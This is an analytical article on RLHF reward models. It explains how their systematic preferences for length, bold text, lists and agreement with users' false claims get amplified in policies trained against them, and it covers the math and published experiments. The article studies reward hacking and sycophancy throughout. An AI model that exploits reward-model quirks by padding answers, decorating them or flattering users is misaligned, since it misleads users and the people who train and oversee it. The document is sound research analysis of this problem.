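# Probing reward models for systematic preferences that policies later exploit

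## Reward models and how a policy learns their preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It relies on comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a general formula for a good answer. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives answers a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses actions in a given situation. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

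A reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Some of its errors are noise, but others are systematic. For example, the score may rise when an answer is longer, contains bold text, or agrees with the user's claim, even when this doesn't make the answer better. Saying that a reward model "prefers" long answers means that it makes this kind of error. A policy trained against such a score may become long-winded or agreeable. Since the reward model exists before reinforcement learning starts, developers could in principle inspect it first to find out which bad habits to expect. Whether that works is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing where the score comes from and how optimization uses it.

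### From comparisons to a score

Much of the standard recipe comes from OpenAI's work on summarization and on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by their labelers. This gave them a base policy, the model before it is optimized against a reward. They then asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Pairs of responses with the preferred one marked are called preference data.

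Their reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The team removed the final layer, which produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, connects these numbers to the labelers' choices:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

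Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that scores 0.5 higher than the other wins about 62% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down until the implied probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

This loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero). If the winning answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whether the labelers liked length itself or the information that long answers tend to carry. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

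### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. Developers draw N responses from the policy, score each one with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes responses more probable if they scored higher than expected and less probable if they scored lower. A separate network, called the critic or value function, predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the policy instead writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus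 the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Because of that division, the size of a bias can be a poor guide to its effect on the policy. If the responses in a group differ only in whether they have some trait, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference in score, so a preference of 0.05 pushes the policy exactly as hard as a preference of 5. A trait is not reinforced if no response in the group has it. With groups of eight, a trait present in one response in a thousand appears in fewer than one group in a hundred.

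Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without training a separate reward model. The policy's log-probabilities relative to the base policy's serve as the reward. Optimizing too far is still a danger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park et al., 2024) found that a curve first fitted to ordinary RLHF also describes how DPO-type policies improve and then deteriorate.

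Laboratories now combine several reward signals. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek's own model as a generative judge, a language model that writes out a verdict, and taking a vote over repeated verdicts on open-ended questions. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge marks each report against a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric, and the total reward adds terms for format, citations and use of search. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete rubric items leave less room for the judge's biases, but *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that models small enough to run locally were often too lenient as rubric graders. The argument that follows applies to any of these signals because it takes the score as given and concerns only the effects of optimizing it.

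### What optimization does to a trait

The usual statement of the goal in RLHF balances reward against drift from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the base policy did. It is zero when the two coincide. The number β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β makes drift cheaper. (Ouyang and colleagues, like many others, write β for the coefficient on the penalty, which is the inverse of this one.)

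The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Solving this expression for r and substituting it into the objective gives (log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β))/β. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π_β. This policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

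Now take a trait, such as agreeing with a false claim in the prompt, and let g be 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest. Write E for an average under the base policy. The trait's frequency after optimization is E[g·e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)]. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and so

$$\frac{E[g] + \beta E[gr]}{1 + \beta E[r]} \;\approx\; E[g] + \beta\big(E[gr] - E[g]E[r]\big)$$

The expression in the last brackets is the covariance of trait and reward, so under weak pressure a trait's frequency changes by β times its covariance with the reward under the base policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this, along with an exact version for any β that has e^(βr) in place of r. It also shows when bias among annotators produces the covariance. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward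 gap, where p is the trait's frequency in the base policy. The gap is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of those without it.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a trait's growth depends heavily on how common it is in the base policy. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with a false claim, the reward gap in favor of agreement is 0.5, β is 2, and all answers within each group score the same. Each agreeing answer then gains a factor of e^(2 × 0.5), about 2.72, relative to the others. The agreeing answers now have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 against 0.7 for the rest, so their share rises from 30% to about 54%. With the same gap and the same β, a trait that starts in 0.1% of answers rises only to about 0.27%.

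| Frequency in the base policy | Weak-pressure estimate | Exact result, β = 2 | Best-of-4, if the trait always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 54% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.27% | 0.4% |

The reward model's preference is the same in both rows. Users would notice the change within a day in the first row, but in the second, someone would have to read hundreds of answers to find one instance, and an evaluation with a few hundred prompts could easily miss it.

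The last column gives the highest agreement rate that best-of-four selection can produce. If every answer that agrees outscores every answer that doesn't, the winner agrees whenever at least one of the four does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.5 would change the frequencies much less if it were small relative to the spread of rewards.

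A rare trait can still become common, but it takes more pressure. In the example where scores are equal within each group, pressure adds β × gap to the trait's log-odds, so its frequency follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. Raising the rare trait's frequency from 0.1% to 50% would take a β of about 14, or 693 draws with best-of-N in its most favorable case.

Under strong pressure, the average gap does not reliably predict even the direction of change. In another invented example, 30% of answers agree. Of these, 95% score −1 and 5% score +5, while every other answer scores 0. Agreement lowers the score by 0.7 on average, and at β = 0.1 its frequency falls to about 29%. At β = 1, however, it rises to about 77%, because the few agreeing answers that score +5 have their weight multiplied by about 148 and outweigh all the others combined. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample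 of this type, which is a reason to examine the top of the reward distribution as well as its mean.

PPO approximates the formula when the policy is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. But many recent runs drop the KL penalty from which the formula is derived. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports removing it to encourage exploration, and the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) don't use one either. No setting in such a run corresponds to β, and the pressure depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and when the developers stop. It seems sensible to use the covariance to predict which way a trait will move, and to rely on it much less for predicting how far.

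### Measuring a preference directly

A reward gap between natural responses mixes the trait with everything that accompanies it. Long answers contain more facts than short ones, so a higher average score for long answers does not establish that the reward model rewards length as such. The remedy is a counterfactual pair: two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single trait. With n such pairs, where y⁺ has the trait and y⁻ lacks it, the average score difference is

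$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment close to this. Labelers improved summaries with the smallest edits they could make, and the experiment tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. The larger of two reward models did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Each edit changed quality along with length, so the pairs did not isolate the effect of length. But the human judges saw the same edits, and the gap between them and the reward model is hard to explain except as a bias toward longer summaries.

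Counterfactual pairs and natural responses can give different results. For example, a reward model's scores might not depend on headings, while the base policy's answers with headings happen to be more thorough. Counterfactual pairs would show a difference of zero, but the gap between natural responses would be positive. Training would still make headings more common because they accompany thoroughness, which the reward model scores highly. The covariance formula uses the natural gap, so forecasts should use that gap too. Developers who want to repair the reward model need counterfactual pairs, which identify what the model itself responds to.

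### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration that a policy can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the proxies with PPO and best-of-N, recording both the proxy and gold scores.

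As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve d(a − b·d) fitted the gold score under best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) fitted it under reinforcement learning, where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and by twice that distance the gain in gold score is gone. Larger proxies and more preference data softened the decline, but a KL penalty did not. In these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without it, though this result might be sensitive to the settings used.

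The pattern does not depend on artificial labelers. Stiennon and colleagues had already asked people to judge summaries from policies under increasing pressure, and found that quality improved at first and later fell until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. Nor does it go away with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, a quantity that increases by only about 40% over that whole range. (For their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well. Either way the returns diminish fast.)

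These curves describe quality as one number, so they show that something in the proxy goes wrong under optimization pressure but not which habit the policy has picked up. They also cannot reveal a flaw that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a version of this limitation, noting that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people want. A bias toward length or flattery may well begin in that mismatch.

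Each trait therefore has to be studied separately, and for each one researchers need to find out three things. The first is whether the reward model has the preference, which counterfactual pairs and reward gaps can help show. The second is whether the policy acquires it. Only a comparison of the policy before and after optimization can show this, and a preference measured on one set of responses may not hold for the responses an optimized policy produces. The third is whether anyone knew before training that the policy would acquire the preference. Researchers who notice that a finished model flatters its users, and then find a preference for flattery in the reward model, have explained the behavior but not predicted it. To predict it, they would have needed to measure the preference before training and have some reason to single out flattery from the other things a reward model might favor.

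## Longer answers

Length is easy to measure, because a program can count the tokens (words and word fragments) in a model's answers before and after training. Researchers on several early RLHF projects noticed that their models wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning, but mostly treated this as a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the added length to the reward models.

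### A reward gain made mostly of length

The researchers used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, which was prompted to make one reply in each pair worse. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy, both starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

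The preference for length was measured as the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Pooling responses to different prompts would raise the correlation, because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. A policy can't exploit that pattern, since it can't choose its prompts.

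| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Singhal and colleagues compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more responses. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. Almost all the improvement came from responses shifting into bins that already scored higher.

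The 2% figure is not very reliable, because the trained WebGPT policy wrote so much more than the original that few length bins contained responses from both. A second run with three times the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together. In that run, the share of the gain at equal length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so the main finding holds for two of the three datasets. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

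The next experiment replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy before PPO. The table gives the win rates and the average lengths in tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
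|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the original policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The simulated annotators may like long answers to some extent, but they did not always prefer the longer ones. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer answers than training on the length reward did, and the annotators liked them less.

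The KL penalty probably explains the difference. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from its starting point, so it would incur a larger penalty than gaining length by describing more. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies wrote even longer answers on these two datasets (167 and 163 tokens), and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

Oddly, these strong correlations also came from only mild imbalances in the labels. Always picking the longer answer is right only 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, yet that dataset produced the highest correlation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' score differences over several rounds of training and found that most pairs stayed near zero. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. There seems to have been little else in the data that the reward models could learn, so their scores followed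 length more closely than the labels did.

### Does length itself raise the score?

None of this establishes that the reward models respond to length itself. They could be scoring detail, polish or effort, which long answers tend to have more of. Separating these requires counterfactual pairs. A language model can produce them in bulk by rewriting each response to be longer or shorter, but it changes other things too.

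In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewriting every response twice. In one of their examples, ArmoRM, an open reward model, gives a score of 0.117 to a short, sloppily typed Reddit answer about the history of first-person shooters. GPT-4o, instructed to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, produces a version that scores 0.155. Someone who compared the original with this single rewrite would attribute the whole increase of 0.038 to length.

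GPT-4o then shortens its own rewrite, and the new short version scores 0.147. It gives roughly the same answer as the first short version, but GPT-4o has tidied the prose, which accounts for 0.031 of the increase. The remaining 0.007 is the difference between GPT-4o's two versions, and this is the estimate for the effect of length.

In general, let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of response y to have length w. The estimate for a response that starts out short is

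$$r(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long})) - r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long}),\text{short}))$$

and for one that starts out long it is

$$r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{short}),\text{long})) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{short}))$$

Every term is now the score of a rewritten text. If GPT-4o always corrects typos, both sides of the subtraction include the benefit of corrected typos, so it cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their contribution to the reward adds to those of length and the rest of the content without interaction.

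The paper's printed sample of eight answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, is too small to support conclusions about ArmoRM, but it illustrates the correction. The original long answers score 0.014 higher on average than the original short ones. The average difference is 0.019 when each original is compared with its rewrite, and 0.002 with the double rewrite, where three of the eight individual differences are negative.

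The method also passed tests in which the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier. Sentiment shouldn't depend on length, so the true effect of length was close to zero. They then resampled a set of film reviews to raise the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The plain comparison of long and short reviews changed a lot as a result, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

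For several leading reward models, plain comparisons found a much larger effect of length than double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of how people have measured it.

That conclusion may go too far, because length fits the first assumption badly. Shortening an answer can delete facts, and a rewriter told to lengthen the result without changing anything else can't recover them, so it has to pad or invent. For answers that started out long, the double rewrite therefore comes close to measuring the effect of extra words without extra information. A value near zero is good evidence that the reward model doesn't score padded answers higher, but it doesn't show how the model scores the longer answers that a policy would actually write.

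Reber and colleagues did not train a policy, and they note that it isn't clear how their estimates carry over to one. The plain gap is still the relevant quantity for forecasting a policy's behavior, since optimization promotes whatever correlates with reward. But their classifier test shows how much a plain gap depends on the mix of texts in the sample, so a developer who wants a forecast has to measure the gap on the base policy's own responses rather than on Reddit answers.

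### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Some preference for length is legitimate. A reader who asks how vaccines work will usually want more than one sentence, and a reward model that scored all lengths equally would not reflect that preference.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the useful part of length from the rest. They divided quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. GPT-4 answered 805 instructions in several styles and judged each version against its ordinary answer.

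Repeating an answer three times in a row made it longer but no more informative, and the repeated answers won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also won less than half the time. When the prompts varied only the amount of detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 70% of their comparisons. These results fit the earlier finding that annotators preferred the length-trained policy to the longest of eight samples, even where the policy's answers were shorter.

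The experiment used GPT-4 as the judge, and a trained reward model may behave differently. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a detail is true or whether the reader wanted it. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a wordy answer over the concise one that people preferred.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. The curve could have this shape because extra words add useful detail only up to a point, or because the reward model has a length bias that saturates. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole curve as bias and try to remove it, though they concede that human preferences may not be independent of length.

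A flattening curve is another reason to be cautious about the RATE estimates. They compare "longer" with "shorter" in a single average, so the estimate could be near zero for a reward model that favored length in brief answers and penalized it in long ones.

Still, part of the preference is clearly an error. Zhao and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that people had already judged. When people preferred the longer answer, a reward model built on Gemma2-9B agreed 81% of the time. When they preferred the shorter one, it agreed only 48% of the time, slightly below chance. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 81% and 57%. A reward model that favored length only as much as people do would not err so much more often when people preferred the shorter answer. The summary-editing experiment by Stiennon and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

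The Stack data offer perhaps the best evidence that much of the length preference was dispensable. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. A new reward model trained on the remaining pairs had a correlation with length of −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated annotators preferred it to the original PPO policy 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, a reward model trained on data balanced the same way was right only 52.6% of the time, which suggests that reward models learn very little from that dataset apart from length. How much of a length preference is spurious seems to depend on the dataset, so a single figure for all reward models would not mean much.

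### From the correlation to the policy's length

Balancing the pairs was one of three changes that Singhal and colleagues made to the preference data. They report the reward model's correlation with length and the policy's average length in tokens for eleven policies, including those trained with the original reward models. Each cell below gives the correlation, then the length.

| Reward model trained on | WebGPT (100 before PPO) | Stack (203 before PPO) | RLCD (59 before PPO) |
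|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.72, 230 | 0.55, 257 | 0.67, 94 |
| Length-balanced pairs | −0.13, none reported | −0.09, 148 | 0.62, 82 |
| Original pairs plus pairs with an off-topic answer as the loser | 0.35, 139 | 0.37, 256 | 0.43, 112 |
| Only pairs with low-confidence predictions | 0.67, 141 | 0.31, 244 | 0.57, 97 |

The sign of the correlation would have correctly predicted whether answers got longer or shorter in all eleven cases. The ten policies trained against reward models with a positive correlation wrote longer answers than before, and the one trained against a reward model with a negative correlation wrote shorter ones. A separate reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. These results don't count as successful forecasts, because the study doesn't report predictions made before the runs, and researchers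 already knew that RLHF tends to lengthen answers.

The reward models' correlations with length would have poorly predicted how much longer answers became. On RLCD, the policy trained on the reward model with the lowest correlation gave the longest answers, nearly double the starting length. On WebGPT, reward models with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 led to almost identical lengths. Training settings also had a large effect. Tripling the KL penalty with the original WebGPT reward model reduced the policy's average answer from 230 tokens to 120. Some figures in the table also reflect a ceiling, because the evaluation cut answers off at about 256 tokens and two of the Stack policies had reached that limit.

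The covariance formula for traits explains why a correlation can't give the size. It also works for a quantity such as length, ℓ, and under weak pressure it becomes

$$E_{\beta}[\ell] \;\approx\; E[\ell] + \beta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\ell}\,\sigma_{r}$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and reward among the base policy's responses to a prompt, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of length and reward. Two reward models with the same ρ can push length by very different amounts if one spreads its scores more widely. (GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so σ_r largely drops out there, but the spread of lengths still counts.)

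A reward model's preference for longer answers can have little effect on its accuracy when the answers are similar in length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that all the reward models analyzed favored the longer candidate in pairs of scenarios about utilitarianism, with each extra token raising the odds of winning by roughly 7 to 15%. But the candidates averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, and adjusting for length changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.03.

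More recent reward models still show the correlation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.37, even for models whose training was meant to eliminate length bias. Pooled figures can mislead, however. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average size of the pooled correlation on one set of prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, four of the five now had negative correlations, meaning that they tended to favor shorter answers. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have expected almost no pressure on length.

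Zhao and colleagues estimated more directly how length bias affects a policy. They compared ordinary reward models with versions trained to depend less on length, using the same starting policies. In one test, they relabeled 8,000 existing pairs with each reward model and trained a policy on the labels with DPO. In the other, they used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses.

| Average tokens with the ordinary and the less biased reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
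|---|---|---|
| DPO | 254 and 174 | 267 and 189 |
| Best-of-8 | 148 and 125 | 179 and 123 |

The ordinary reward model led to longer answers every time, as expected from its errors on the judged pairs. The gap in error rate between the two kinds of pair was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Gemma's answers also lengthened more under best-of-8, by 46% compared with 18% for Qwen. Under DPO, however, Qwen's answers lengthened more, by 46% compared with 41% for Gemma.

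The reward curve flattened near 100 tokens, but the DPO policies trained on the ordinary labels wrote answers averaging more than 250 tokens. The comparison is loose because the curve and the policy lengths come from different sets of prompts. But DPO learns from the labels on existing pairs, and a policy that learns from short answers that longer ones win may well keep lengthening its answers past the point where extra length stops raising the reward.

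## Lists, bold text and other surface style

Formatting is almost as easy to measure as length. Chat models write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which double asterisks mark bold text and a number or hyphen at the start of a line marks a list item. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting the double asterisks in a response. Formatting is also easier than length to isolate in counterfactual pairs, because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place.

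### Which formats win

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) started with existing preference data. One dataset has about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Another has about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

In the human votes, 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold text, and 38.8% and 31.7% contained lists. The gaps were wider in GPT-4's choices, at 42.8% and 16.8% for bold text and 61.7% and 50.0% for lists. Emojis and links were rare in both datasets. They were somewhat more common in the answers GPT-4 preferred than in those it rejected, but the differences in the human votes were so small that Zhang and colleagues count them as no preference.

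These gaps are between natural answers, so other differences between the answers could explain them. The preferred answers were also longer, by 20% in the human votes and 36% in GPT-4's. AlpacaEval pools answers from 258 models, and the stronger models may happen to use more bold.

To isolate the effect of each format, Zhang and colleagues took answers that used it from seven open chat models and removed the format without changing anything else. They made 200 pairs for each format and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

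| | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an LLM judge | 90 | 71 or 76 | 87 | 87 |
| Skywork-Critic, which writes out a verdict | 99 | 89 | 75 | 97 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B, which compares two answers | 97 | 94 | 85 | 71 |
| FsfairX, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model | 96 | 69 | 65 | 15 |
| OffsetBias, which is FsfairX retrained against other biases | 78 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
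| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98 | 51 | 27 | 55 |
| Zephyr, a DPO policy used as a reward model | 38 | 50 or 82 | 58 | 27 |

(The paper's summary and its detailed counts disagree about lists for two of the models, so the table gives both figures.)

With 200 pairs, a model with no preference for a format could easily land 7 points away from 50% by chance. Most of these results are well outside that range. Every model except Zephyr favored bold text, but Skywork-Critic favored emojis in 97% of pairs and FsfairX in only 15%. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model favors decoration in general. Training against other biases doesn't reliably reduce these format preferences. OffsetBias, which was built from FsfairX, favored bold text less often than FsfairX did but favored lists more often.

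Formatting can also outweigh differences in substance. GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous of two solutions to a trigonometry problem higher, but reversed the ranking after Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other solution in bold. They chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

A win rate also doesn't show the size of the preference. A reward model that outputs a number almost never gives two responses the same score, so a 98% win rate could come from score differences too small to affect a policy much.

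### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues next created format preferences on purpose. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from several models, and deleted the samples that contained the formats under study. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version, trained reward models on these mixtures, and repeated the 200-pair tests.

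| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | none reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. The filtering partly explains the result, because it removed the formatted answers and left the added pairs as the only evidence about bold text in the data. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, so the reward model had to reward the format to fit them.

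Ordinary data can produce preferences that are just as strong. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback pairs without the filtering chose the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Yet in a widely used edition of that dataset, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones. The reward model turned a mild imbalance in the labels into a near-uniform preference, as with length on WebGPT.

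Deleting every pair with a formatted answer brought both win rates close to 50%, but it also removed 57% of the data. The reward model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that has two outputs, one of which absorbs the part of the score that tracks formatting. When they discarded that output, the bold version won 50.5% of the time and the list version 53%, and accuracy on the same questions was 72.8%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that another method also brings the win rates close to 50% in the same setup. Zhang and colleagues used their repaired reward model to rank existing chat models and did not train a policy against it.

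### What the policies did

For best-of-N, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already formats heavily, and a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists. Going from a single response to the best of 256 raised the share of answers with bold from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are small for so much selection, given that this reward model had scored the bold version higher in 83% of the test pairs and the list version higher in 80%. Natural responses to a prompt differ in much more than formatting, and those other differences probably determined which response scored highest in most cases. For some prompts, the chat model may also format nearly all of its responses the same way, so selecting among them would barely change the formatting.

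Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO. The model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst of the five to form a pair. They did this with four reward models, and both formats became more common every time.

One of the four reward models had no planted preferences, and the list version had won only 51% of its test pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples does not fully remove a bias. That may be true of bold, but a 51% win rate is no sign of a preference for lists as such. More likely, the reward model scored the policy's answers with lists higher because they were also longer or more thorough. A developer who relied on the counterfactual pairs would have wrongly expected no growth in lists from this reward model.

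The largest changes came from training that repeatedly samples from the current policy. These runs started from a different model, Llama-3-8B-SFT, which almost never used bold. The reward model again had both planted preferences. Offline DPO used responses from the starting policy for all 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the latest policy for each round.

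| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The difference between offline and iterative DPO shows how a rare trait can become common. If 0.37% of responses contain bold and these are spread evenly over the prompts, fewer than 2% of prompts will have at least one bold response among five, so the reward model will rarely have a chance to favor bold. After its first round, iterative DPO had produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run. With bold in 4.2% of responses, about 19% of prompts would have at least one bold response among five, so the second round would have had many more chances to reward it.

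Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. If the KL-penalized problem is solved exactly, three such rounds at pressure β give the same policy as one round at 3β. A developer who looked only at the penalty within each round would underestimate the total pressure.

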